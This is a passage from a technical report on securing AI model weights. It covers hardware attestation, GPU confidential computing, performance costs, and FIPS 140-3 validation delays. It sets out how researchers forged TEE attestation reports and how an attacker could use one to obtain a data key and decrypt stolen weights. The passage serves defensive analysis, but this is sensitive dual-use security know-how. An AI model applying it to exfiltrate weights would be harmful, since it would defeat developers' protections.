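Chuang and colleagues got different results against each company's product:

- **Intel.** They extracted the key that vouches for a machine's reports, from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With it they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.
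- **AMD.** They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the memory bus.
- **NVIDIA.** They passed off a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, then ran workloads with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's check. They didn't need to extract the GPU's key, because the forged CPU report removed the link between the two.

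The AMD result also matters for validated software libraries, because their certificates don't cover the computer's memory. The OpenSSL code took the same time for every key, the standard defense against timing attacks, but the key still leaked through memory.

### Why a forged report is enough

Suppose an attacker has a copy of the encrypted version 42 and has extracted the report-signing key from one Intel server. The attacker looks up the loader's approved hash, which isn't secret, and writes a false report that a confidential virtual machine is running that loader. The report includes a public key the attacker generated on a laptop.

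The key service finds that the signature is valid, the certificate belongs to a real Intel processor, the hash is on the approved list, and the random number is fresh. A borrowed GPU report also passes. The HSM unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the laptop's public key and sends it. The attacker then decrypts 2 TB of weights with ordinary software.

Every algorithm in this exchange worked as designed, and every module could have had a certificate. The attacker didn't have to guess the data key because the key service sent it. Cryptography can show that a particular key signed the report, but not whether someone has copied that key out of the chip.

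The damage can also spread beyond one machine. If the policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can extract a key from a server bought for the purpose, so even excellent guards at the developer's data center wouldn't prevent the attack.

### How the chipmakers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to an earlier attack from KU Leuven and other universities. AMD isn't entirely consistent, since in December 2025 it released fixes for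 a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the researchers told NVIDIA in June 2025, and the company acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement. In August, Nertney and Mandakolathur still listed as a goal that interposers on memory and PCIe connections "cannot leak data or code". They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, but that description hardly fits the TEE.Fail device, which cost $1,000 and was made with tweezers and a soldering iron.

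The chipmakers' position makes sense for a large cloud, where the provider guards the building and the TEE protects customers from remote intruders and most of the provider's staff. It makes much less sense when the owner of the weights wants protection from whoever has the machine. Google's certified server for the connected version of Gemini has fifth-generation Xeon processors and DDR5 memory and depends on SGX attestation, the combination that Chuang and colleagues broke. They didn't test Google's product, and it may have defenses that Google hasn't described. But a customer who owns the server has physical access to it. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for TEEs that protect against physical attacks, and Intel and AMD say theirs don't protect against the one Chuang and colleagues used.

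### What a key service can still check

A developer can restrict its policy to a list of individual processors in buildings it trusts, so that a key extracted from a server bought elsewhere fails the check. Chuang and colleagues recommend either this or checking the machine's location, and report that several blockchain projects have begun doing both. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related scheme in which the organization that holds a machine endorses it. These measures help when the cloud provider is trusted, but not against a customer who attacks a machine on the list.

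Revoking a leaked key helps only if someone discovers the leak. TEE.fail demonstrated its attack with a bot that issued fake attestation reports, and Intel updated its revocation lists in response. Intel noted that a verifier using an old cached list would still accept the fake reports. Air-gapped sites are the most exposed to this because they can't fetch a new list on demand.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another option, in which the accelerator proves its state and receives the data key, while the host CPU only passes along ciphertext. The host would then never hold the weights or the key in a form it could decrypt. The accelerator's signing key would still have to stay secret, and the accelerator's memory would become the main target for attackers.

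Physical security doesn't prevent every forged attestation report. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on SEV-SNP that works entirely in software. A malicious cloud host can use it to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and to forge attestation reports, and the researchers measured a 100% success rate. In a milder attack, a malicious host infers some of a virtual machine's data from how the machine uses shared parts of the processor. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that careful programming inside the TEE can prevent this.

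Firmware flaws are easier to repair than flaws in a memory encryption engine. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so after a fix comes out, the key service can refuse keys to machines that haven't installed it. That may take hundreds of servers offline until someone updates them, and an operator under pressure to keep a model running will be tempted to delay removing the old version from the approved list.

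## Weights in accelerator memory during use

Once a server has received the data key and loaded a model, the weights stay unencrypted in its accelerators' memory, often for weeks. Encryption on the drive and the network does not protect this copy, so its security depends on access controls inside the chip and on the difficulty of tapping memory that shares a package with the processor.

### Why the weights have to be readable

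A model produces each token by multiplying its inputs by its weights, but AES scrambles the weights so thoroughly that arithmetic on their encrypted values gives meaningless results. A toy cipher that XORs numbers with a key illustrates the problem. With a weight of 3, an input of 2, and a key of 4, encrypting the weight gives 7. Multiplying that by the input gives 14, which decrypts to 10 instead of the correct answer, 6.

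A chip can keep its memory encrypted and decrypt each weight as it reads it. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its separate memory chips, according to the release notes for the company's confidential computing software (NVIDIA, 2025). That stops someone who taps the circuit board, but the cores still work on plaintext. Only dedicated circuits on the chip could decrypt the weights fast enough. A B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, reads its memory at about 8 TB/s. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one core of a current server processor decrypts AES-256-GCM at up to 13.9 GB/s. Keeping up with the B200 would therefore take nearly 600 cores.

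### The nearest controls in SP 800-53

An agency can fully meet SC-28(1) and SC-8(1) using only validated modules and still have a plaintext copy of the model in every accelerator. Three other controls come closest to covering that copy.

| Control | Requirement | Baselines | For loaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-4 Information in shared system resources | Prevent unauthorized transfer of information through shared resources | Moderate, high | The next user of a GPU must not find weights left in its memory |
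| SC-39 Process isolation | Keep a separate execution domain for each running process | All | Another program on the server can't read the model's memory |
| SC-49 Hardware-enforced separation | Use hardware to separate the security domains that the organization names | None | Could separate the accelerator from its host |

None of these requires encryption, and no control in the catalog requires a system to compute on encrypted data. SC-39 is also easy to meet, since any modern operating system gives each program its own address space, but an administrator can still read all of them. SC-4 clearly applies to a rented GPU that passes from one customer to the next, but it may not apply to a cluster that one developer uses alone, because NIST's discussion excludes components with a single user.

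Of the three, only SC-49 could protect weights from the host's administrator. An organization has to choose it and then name the accelerator and the host as separate domains.

### How NVIDIA's confidential mode works

NVIDIA has published little about the inner workings of its confidential mode. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the design together for the H100 from patents, talks, the open-source part of the driver and their own experiments. With a model's weights, it works roughly as follows:

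1. **Startup.** The GPU's security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware. A firewall then blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region that can cover about 90% of its memory.
2. **Session.** The driver in the confidential virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU carry out a handshake using SPDM, an industry protocol for secure sessions with devices. Both sides end up with the same master secret and derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for commands, error reports and copies in each direction.
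3. **Encryption.** The driver encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM and places the ciphertext in a shared buffer, which the host can read.
4. **Decryption.** A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes it to the protected region.
5. **Computation.** The cores multiply plaintext weights by plaintext inputs. Once a core has used the protected region, the GPU blocks it from memory outside.
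6. **Output.** The copy engine encrypts whatever leaves the protected region.
7. **Reset.** The GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again.

The weights are in plaintext from step 4 to step 7. The GPU doesn't encrypt them in its own memory because NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package.

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks at the boundary between the host and the GPU by reading all 16 MB of the H100's register space, four bytes at a time, as a hostile host could. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what those registers do.

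The command channel leaked more. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the queue headers and a table of memory addresses readable. The table's first entry is its own address, so a host can find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with that page's address. The headers then show when the driver sends a command and often what type it is. Transfer time also reveals something about transfer size. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

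None of these findings exposed weights or keys. An attacker could use them to learn something about what the GPU is doing, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA with suggested fixes, such as encrypting the headers. The more lasting concern is that much of the system is closed, so Gu and colleagues could only make informed guesses about how the protection works for the software that launches a model's computations.

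### Blackwell, Rubin and other makers' chips

A large model needs several GPUs, but in the H100 generation's multi-GPU mode, NVIDIA leaves traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. Blackwell has encryption circuits on the link itself. The August 2025 release still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, but a user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s were working with full link encryption.

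Direct encrypted transfers, Blackwell's other main change, have been slower to arrive. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that any switch between the processor and the GPU must also support them. Asad and Grunseid's B200 server was still using shared buffers in June 2026.

| GPU | Transfers from the host | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Encrypted, through a shared buffer | Not encrypted | Plaintext behind access controls |
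| B200, B300 | Encrypted, directly where the whole server supports it | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs | Sources disagree |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted, through a shared buffer | One GPU per virtual machine | Traffic to memory chips encrypted |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a large Blackwell chip like the B200, encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid's introduction also describes weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts covers only host transfers, commands and NVLink. NVIDIA's release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200. That difference would make sense because the RTX card's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where someone could reach the wiring, while the B200's are inside the package. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, developers should assume that weights in a B200 are in plaintext.

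NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its next platform, Rubin, would extend confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and their CPUs. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security*, an article on an investor site, says AMD has instead prioritized open standards for its Helios rack.

Other makers offer less, or have disclosed less. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews with more than 20 industry and government experts, lists AMD's MI300 with SEV-SNP and AWS's Nitro and Trainium as available hardware for confidential computing. But SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's server processors and doesn't by itself protect the memory of an attached accelerator. AWS relies mainly on Nitro, the custom hardware and minimal hypervisor under its servers, which gives AWS staff no way to log in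 to a customer's machine. In 2024 AWS said it planned to encrypt data all the way from a Nitro enclave to its Trainium2 chips.

In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini on Google's TPUs. Google says hardware isolation keeps users' data from its own staff. The weights are Google's own, so the service doesn't show that an outside developer could hide weights from Google on a rented TPU.

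### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, ran each model twice on the same server, with confidential mode on and then off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports similar tests on its newer B300, shown in the last row of the table.

| Model | Hardware | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 16–64 | 34–39% |
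| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 B200 | 1–32 | Too small to measure |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 B200 | 16–64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 B200s | 32 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | 32 | 2.8% and 3.6%, in two sets of runs |
| MiniMax-M2.7, replies of only 256 tokens | 8 B200s | 32 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises that its GPUs run at 98% of normal speed in confidential computing mode, but they reached that in only two of the company's own 14 tests. Still, most large models lose only a few percent, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave the mode off for them.

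The 39% loss has little to do with encrypting weights, which cross the boundary once and then stay put. Most of the cost of confidential mode on a single GPU comes from commands. Each command the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because the driver has to encrypt it. With vLLM, a common program for serving models, one step of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 involves about 185 commands:

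185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 6.8 with it, which matches. Software can avoid most of this by recording the whole sequence of commands and sending it as one, which cut the slowdown from 141% to 4% in a synthetic test. Qwen3-8B lost so much speed for a related reason. Confidential mode made the GPU wait at every step while the server read back the latest token, and a software patch removed the wait.

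Encrypting the links between GPUs causes a slowdown that patches can't remove. The rate for all-reduce, which adds up results from every GPU, fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. Training uses the links heavily, so it ran 10–13% slower on eight B200s. On a $100 million run, that slowdown would add more than $10 million in computing costs.

Encryption also slows loading. Encrypted transfers ran at nearly 10 GB/s in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without encryption. At the encrypted speeds, filling a B200's 183 GB of memory would take 18 to 52 seconds instead of about four. Extra CPU cores don't help, because the driver uses only one core at a time for each GPU's encryption. However, eight GPUs can load in parallel.

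### When a session key runs out

Because AES-GCM can't reuse a nonce, a session between a driver and a GPU can't use one set of keys indefinitely. In its 2024 release notes for the H100, NVIDIA listed key rotation as missing. If the GPU ran out of nonces, the application would crash, and getting new keys required shutting down and relaunching the virtual machine.

The August 2025 notes show a partial fix. They tell users to rotate keys often "in supported modes", which exclude the B200, the RTX PRO 6000 and the H100's multi-GPU mode. In those cases, the operator still has to restart the virtual machine. B200 servers were running newer drivers by June 2026, so an operator should check the notes for its own version.

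How soon a session reaches the limit depends on the size of the counter in each nonce, which the notes don't give. The full nonce has 96 bits, too many values for any machine to use up, so presumably only part of it counts upward. If that part has 32 bits, it allows about 4.3 billion encryption calls. Asad and Grunseid traced bulk transfers and found about 517 KB per call, so a link copying data nonstop at 10 GB/s would reach the limit in 2.6 days. A server that only generates text copies much less data, and at 200 small transfers a second it would take about eight months to reach the limit.

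NVIDIA also warns of "cryptographic wear-out", meaning that an attacker who records enough ciphertext under one key may start to learn something from it. For AES in this mode, the chance is roughly

(number of 16-byte blocks)² ÷ 2^129

A year of nonstop copying at 10 GB/s comes to about 2 × 10^16 blocks, which gives a chance of less than one in a million. Even then, the attacker could only tell the ciphertext from random data, not read the weights, so the crash is the more practical worry.

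Restarting also has a security drawback, because each new virtual machine must request the data key again. Staggering the restarts and scheduling them in advance would make an unexpected request easier to notice.

### Threats to loaded weights

Confidential mode protects best against a compromised host, because the firewall blocks direct reads and the host sees only ciphertext. But the virtual machine holds the driver's session keys and the permissions to configure the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later version of the study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, concludes that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too. TEE.fail and similar attacks on processors therefore matter even if the GPU itself has no flaw. Ordinary bugs in the program that serves the model also matter, because that program runs inside the protected area and can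 read the weights.

Data left in memory is a risk whenever a GPU passes from one user to another. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs that let one program read data another had left in the GPU's small, fast working memory. The company used the flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user. This memory can also hold fragments of weights. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected, and in confidential mode they wipe main memory at reset, which addresses the same problem there.

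Bit-flip attacks damage weights without reading them. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can disturb neighboring rows and change a stored 0 to a 1. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers did this on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card and reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% with a single flip. One flip can do this much damage because it can make a weight far larger. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768.

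The researchers saw no flips on an A100, which has the high-bandwidth memory used in data center GPUs. On the A6000, error-correcting memory repairs single flips but slows the GPU somewhat. The attacker also has to run code on the same GPU, which is unlikely if only one developer uses it. An authentication tag would not catch a flip in the weights, because the software checks the tag when it loads them and the flip happens afterward. Flips in the tables that control access to memory would be more serious, because they might let an attacker read data as well as damage it.

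Vendors exclude physical probing from their threat models. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor under a protective cover, and thousands of tiny connections link the two. An attacker would have to open the package and tap those connections while the chip was running, because the memory loses its contents without power. Gu and colleagues note a high risk of destroying the chip. That risk is a convincing reason to discount an attack by a cloud technician, but a weaker one for a state agency, which could buy the same GPU and ruin as many as it needed for practice. The agency might find it harder to reach a running machine with the weights in it.

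### The SL5 Standard's rules for accelerators

The SL5 Standard is written for that kind of attacker, and Thiergart and colleagues include physical attacks on accelerators in its scope. Besides the hardware key store described earlier, the draft makes these demands on accelerators in weight enclaves:

| Control | Demand |
|---|---|
| SC-49 | The accelerator decides what memory the host can reach, and the host can't override it |
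| SC-8(1) | The accelerator encrypts all traffic to other accelerators, and cuts off the host's access to memory before decrypting anything there |
| SR-9 Tamper resistance | Tamper protection covers every part where data is in plaintext, including cores and memory, and may erase the data |
| SI-7(10) Boot firmware | The accelerator accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed |
| SI-7(15) Code authentication | The accelerator runs only signed code, down to the individual operations that make up a model |

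Signing alone isn't enough for the last of these. One approved operation might copy a block of memory, and another might encrypt a finished reply and send it out. Each is harmless by itself, but a hostile host could use the first to copy the weights and the second to encrypt the copy and send it out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no defense against it.

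They suggest two defenses. Firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's accelerators that doesn't rely on the host's processor for security. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. The second option needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the software harder to write. Researchers who study a model's internals would find fixed operations particularly restrictive.

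Besides excluding physical attacks, Blackwell depends on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor for its memory isolation and code checks, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control both. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether chips that meet the standard will be available in time. A developer that wants them by the task force's target date has to persuade chipmakers now to build them.

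### A secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a "secure weight module", a single tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model. Like an HSM for models, it would answer prompts without releasing the weights.

The module would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. Its memory would have a write-once area for weights and a separate area for inputs and outputs, joined only by fixed circuits that can't carry weights across. An independent monitor would stop the chip if it did anything unexpected. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that a device this simple has certain security properties, which is impractical for an ordinary GPU.

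The experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities and the module eighth, but included neither in their list of the ten most cost-effective. FIPS 140-3 would be only a starting point for the module's casing because the standard's scope doesn't explicitly include state attackers. Firms estimate that sufficiently strong tamper resistance would take 18 months to four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to take several years and suggest that it should slow a model down by less than 10%.

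Even a perfect module could only run a finished model, not train one, so the weights would still exist on ordinary accelerators during training and in every checkpoint. A rival could also use the module's replies to train an imitation. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail in each reply, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they describe the problem as unsolved for many uses. Model designs also change quickly, so a chip with fixed circuits could be out of date by the time it was ready.

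### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the plaintext altogether, because it lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A toy version uses a secret key of 1,009 and hides a number by adding a random multiple of the key:

- 6 becomes 6 + 12 × 1,009 = 12,114
- 7 becomes 7 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,052

A server without the key can multiply the two encrypted numbers to get 61,199,928. The key's owner divides that by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, which is 42.

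This version is easy to break, so real schemes add small random errors. The errors grow with each multiplication until the answer can't be recovered, so the server has to reduce them regularly with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Each encrypted number also takes up much more space than the original.

This is still far too slow for practical use. Recent research systems take tens of seconds or more to produce one token from a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, even on GPUs. At 30 seconds per token, a 500-token reply would take more than four hours. By comparison, in Asad and Grunseid's tests, one B200 without confidential mode served 64 users of Qwen3-8B at once and produced a token for each every 5.5 milliseconds. Intel and others are building special chips for this arithmetic, which could narrow the gap considerably.

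Most of this research is also meant to protect the user from the model's owner, so it encrypts the user's prompt and leaves the weights readable on the server. Encrypting the weights as well would make each multiplication slower. The replies would also come out encrypted, so someone with the key would have to decrypt each one, and that key would need the same protection as the weights.

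## Why validation lags behind new accelerators

NVIDIA announced the H100 GPU in March 2022 and got a FIPS 140-3 certificate for it in late July 2026. By then it had announced two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, and neither name appears on NIST's public lists of modules in testing or review. NIST didn't receive the H100's test report until more than three and a half years after the announcement, so NIST's backlog, the usual explanation for such delays, accounts for less than a fifth of the time.

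### The route to a certificate

NIST publishes two lists of modules that haven't finished validation. The first, Implementation Under Test, covers modules at a testing laboratory. NIST (2026) describes it as a marketing service for vendors that have a testing contract and have delivered the module and its documents. NIST has few details about a module at this stage and doesn't know when the laboratory will finish. The list had 226 entries on November 28, 2026.

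When the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to the second list, Modules In Process. NIST (2026) counted 181 modules there on November 30 and displayed 172 of them, at these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Modules displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost recovery | The laboratory owes NIST's fee | 3 |
| Pending review | The report waits for a reviewer | 13 |
| Review | CMVP staff read the report | 69 |
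| Comment resolution, laboratory | The laboratory or vendor answers the reviewers' comments | 52 |
| Comment resolution, CMVP | The reviewers consider the answers | 19 |
| Pending resubmission | The laboratory has to send a new submission | 13 |
| Finalization | The CMVP completes the certificate | 3 |

NIST is often waiting for a laboratory or vendor to act. Laboratories or vendors still had to provide an answer or a new submission for 65 of the 172 modules. One group of Cisco routers had been in that position since January.

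### How long the queue takes

The sec-certs project saves copies of NIST's lists, so readers can follow one module through the stages. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an AWS security engine shows that the module waited nearly 11 months for its review to begin. The table compares this entry with sec-certs' records for an Intel module and a module from NVIDIA's Vera processor.

| Module | First seen in the queue | Wait before review | Review and comments |
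|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Card Security Engine | May 24, 2025 | 329 days | 48 days |
| Intel FNIC Control Plane | June 7, 2025 | 250 days | 91 days |
| NVIDIA Vera PSC | August 21, 2026 | 26 days | At least 51 days |

The Linux company CIQ tells customers in *FIPS Certification Status* that NIST's review typically takes at least 12 months. That was about right for modules submitted in mid-2025, but it looks too pessimistic for late 2026. The queue held 281 modules on February 9, 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and more than half of those displayed were waiting for a reviewer. By sec-certs' count, the queue held 272 modules on July 10 and 181 at the end of November, when only 13 of those displayed were waiting.

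NIST has also been issuing certificates quickly. It reached number 5164 on February 20, according to NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026). The testing laboratory atsec lists number 5470 under August 6 in its *Cryptographic Testing*. That is about 55 certificates a month, though some probably needed little new review. On February 13, for example, at least three went to companies' own versions of the OpenSSL module.

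A few modules wait much longer. A self-encrypting drive from SK hynix had been pending review for nearly 16 months, since August 8, 2025. Backlog is an unlikely cause, since the Vera module arrived a year later and reached a reviewer within a month. The other three modules shown as pending since 2025 were also SK hynix drives, which suggests a problem specific to that company. Its laboratory may not have paid the fee that NIST requires before starting a review, but NIST doesn't publish the reason for the delay.

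The worst case in these records is a Google module that encrypts data on its way to storage. sec-certs first recorded it in June 2021. It reached finalization, normally the last step, in May 2022 and stayed there for 721 days. NIST then put it on hold, and it was still in the validation process in September 2024, after 1,177 days.

### The H100's path

| Date | Status of the H100 |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | NVIDIA announces it |
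| February 22, 2024 | Original date on the under-test list |
| August 25, 2025 | New date on the under-test list |
| October 14, 2025 | Still under test |
| February 9, 2026 | With NIST, waiting for a reviewer |
| July 24, 2026 | In review |
| July 25, 2026 | CMVP considering answers to its comments |
| July 28 or 29, 2026 | Certified |

NIST's under-test list is misleading about when the process began. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from August 2025 has the H100 under February 22, 2024, but in October 2025 sec-certs recorded the same GPU with a date of August 25, 2025. The list includes no reason for the change.

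Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an undated announcement from NVIDIA's certification consultant, reports a Level 2 validation under certificate 5446. NIST appears to number certificates in order, which would date this one to July 28 or 29, based on its neighbors. atsec dates certificate 5445 to July 28. ExecutiveBiz reports that certificate 5450 belongs to a Thales HSM, and Thales TCT (2026) announced that validation on July 29. The last steps were fast, since sec-certs still listed the GPU as in review on July 24 and as in comment resolution a day later.

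These dates show where the time went:

- **Announcement to under-test listing:** 23 months
- **Under-test listing to submission:** at least 600 days
- **Submission to certificate:** at most 287 days

Even if NIST had approved the report on the day it arrived, the H100 would have been more than three and a half years old. The early delay may be because a laboratory needs finished firmware to test. For example, NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024 but was still updating firmware to enable the B200's confidential mode in August 2025. If NVIDIA put a Blackwell GPU on the under-test list in December 2026 and it moved at the H100's pace, the certificate would arrive in the spring of 2029. The shorter queue might bring that forward by several months.

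The certificate's name suggests that it covers the whole GPU, but the boundary in NVIDIA's security policy is what counts. A buyer who wants to rely on certificate 5446 for model weights should check three points in that document:

- whether the boundary includes the engine that decrypts weights arriving from the host, or only the processor that holds the GPU's identity key
- which firmware versions it covers, and whether they support confidential mode
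- which boards it covers, and whether the closely related H200 is among them

The weights in the H100's memory are in plaintext, and Level 2's tamper evidence protects little against an attacker who doesn't mind leaving traces.

### Vera and the accelerators that aren't listed

Vera is the CPU that NVIDIA pairs with its Rubin GPUs, and "PSC" probably means its platform security controller. The module was still in review on November 6, 2026, but NIST did not display it among the modules in review on November 30. NIST may have certified it, hidden the entry or removed it from the process. Certification is plausible because the H100 went from review to a certificate in about four days, but no certificate number or announcement confirms it. A certificate for Vera's security controller would not cover the Rubin GPU.

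| Product | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Certified at Level 2 |
| NVIDIA Vera security controller | Unclear |
| NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | Not listed by name |
| Google TPU | Not listed by name; several Google storage and cryptography engines under test |
| AWS Trainium | Not listed by name; Nitro network and storage encryption under test |
| AMD Instinct | Not listed by name; security processors in two generations of server CPUs certified at Level 1 |

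A chip's name being missing from both lists is only weak evidence that it hasn't been validated or isn't being validated. NIST hid ten entries across the two lists, vendors sometimes use code names or the name of a component, and a chip leaves both lists once it has a certificate. Still, a buyer can't rely on a validation that the vendor won't identify, so for compliance purposes these accelerators are unvalidated until someone produces a certificate number.

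The delay can shrink, as it did for AMD's server processors. AMD launched its Genoa generation in November 2022, and atsec dates the certificate for Genoa's security processor to January 2025, 26 months later. For the next generation, Turin, the gap was 12 months. AMD could presumably reuse much of the first design and its paperwork. Both certificates cover only a small security processor within the CPU. The same kind of processor signs the attestation reports that a key service checks, but a buyer would have to confirm that the certificate covers that function. The processor modules that Intel lists by name as under test are for PCs, not the Xeon servers that usually host accelerators.

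### When a fix ends the validation

A certificate names exact versions, and NIST (2025) lets a product claim compliance only while it, "throughout its life-cycle, continues to use the validated version". OpenSSL's users had this problem with the timing leak, but they could at least switch between versions, which isn't always possible with a GPU.

According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a server with firmware 1.8.0 or later for Hopper, the H100's generation, can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. This is usually good practice because it stops an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known flaw. But if a certificate covered only 1.7.1 and NVIDIA fixed a serious flaw in 1.8.0, an operator who installed the fix couldn't return to the validated version and would have to wait for NVIDIA to get the new one certified.

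Attestation makes this harder. In the example, a carefully configured key service would require 1.8.0 while the agency's auditor would require 1.7.1, and no server could satisfy both.

Frequent updates widen the gap. If a chipmaker released firmware every four months and each version needed a year for testing and review, the newest validated firmware would always be at least three releases old. More experienced vendors put several versions through validation at once. In November 2026, Apple had cryptographic modules for its 2025 operating systems with NIST and those for its 2026 systems at a laboratory. Amazon had version 4 of its AWS-LC library in review in July and version 5 in review by the end of October.

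FedRAMP's January 2025 policy on cryptographic modules lets a cloud provider run an updated version of a validated module before NIST has certified the update, and favors doing so when the validated version has a known vulnerability. The provider still has to document what it runs. A provider with a validated H100 could therefore install new firmware promptly. However, the policy only helps once some version of a module has a certificate, so it doesn't help with a Blackwell GPU that has never had one. It also covers only cloud services that go through FedRAMP, not a cluster that an agency runs for itself.

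### NIST's attempts to speed things up

In 2024 NIST began issuing interim validations, which rely more heavily on the laboratory's report and last two years instead of the usual five. Entrust's nShield 5s HSM had an interim validation before it received its full certificate in June 2026, so customers could use it as a validated module in the meantime. However, NIST looks less closely at first, so an error in the laboratory's work could take longer to find.

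NIST is also automating validation. Algorithm tests already run through an online system, and a newer project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence aims to have software check much of the remaining evidence, which reviewers now read. Automation would suit self-tests and version numbers better than the physical inspection of a GPU.

The queue shrank by more than a third between February and November 2026, but the public lists don't show how much of that came from automation. Around March 21, NIST also renamed several tracking stages, and the new names show whether the CMVP or the laboratory has to act. That may have prompted some laboratories to answer sooner.

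### The end of FIPS 140-2

Until September 21, 2026, a buyer whose vendor had no FIPS 140-3 certificate could often rely on an older FIPS 140-2 certificate. NIST's transition period ended on that date, and the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical. Agencies can therefore keep those modules in existing systems but shouldn't choose them for new ones.

The change affects paperwork more than security. An HSM that wrapped data keys properly on September 20 still did so on September 22. The change matters most to organizations that are expanding. A developer could keep running a storage cluster built on FIPS 140-2 drives but would need different drives for a second cluster, and many candidates were still in NIST's validation queue. The deadline didn't affect the H100, whose certificate is under FIPS 140-3.

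The deadline doesn't seem to have lengthened NIST's queue, which fell from 244 modules on July 24 to 181 on November 30. In February the queue still included at least two FIPS 140-2 submissions, from Infineon and Trend Micro, but by November every displayed entry was for FIPS 140-3.

### What to do with an unvalidated accelerator

A developer that wants to run a model for an agency on Blackwell GPUs has three realistic choices, and most would probably combine the first two.

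An operator can do the required encryption outside the accelerator, with an HSM, a validated library on the server's CPU and validated encryptors between sites. Compliance then doesn't depend on any cryptography the accelerator performs. wolfSSL is taking this approach for smaller computers, NVIDIA's Jetson Orin boards. Its *NVIDIA Jetson GPU boards getting FIPS 140-3 OE certification* describes encryption software that runs alongside the GPU, but the software's validation for those boards is still in progress.

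This leaves the path from the CPU to the GPU, the links between GPUs, and the GPU's memory. The developer can protect the first two with locked rooms and guarded racks. It should also keep the GPU's own encryption on, even though that encryption doesn't count toward compliance.

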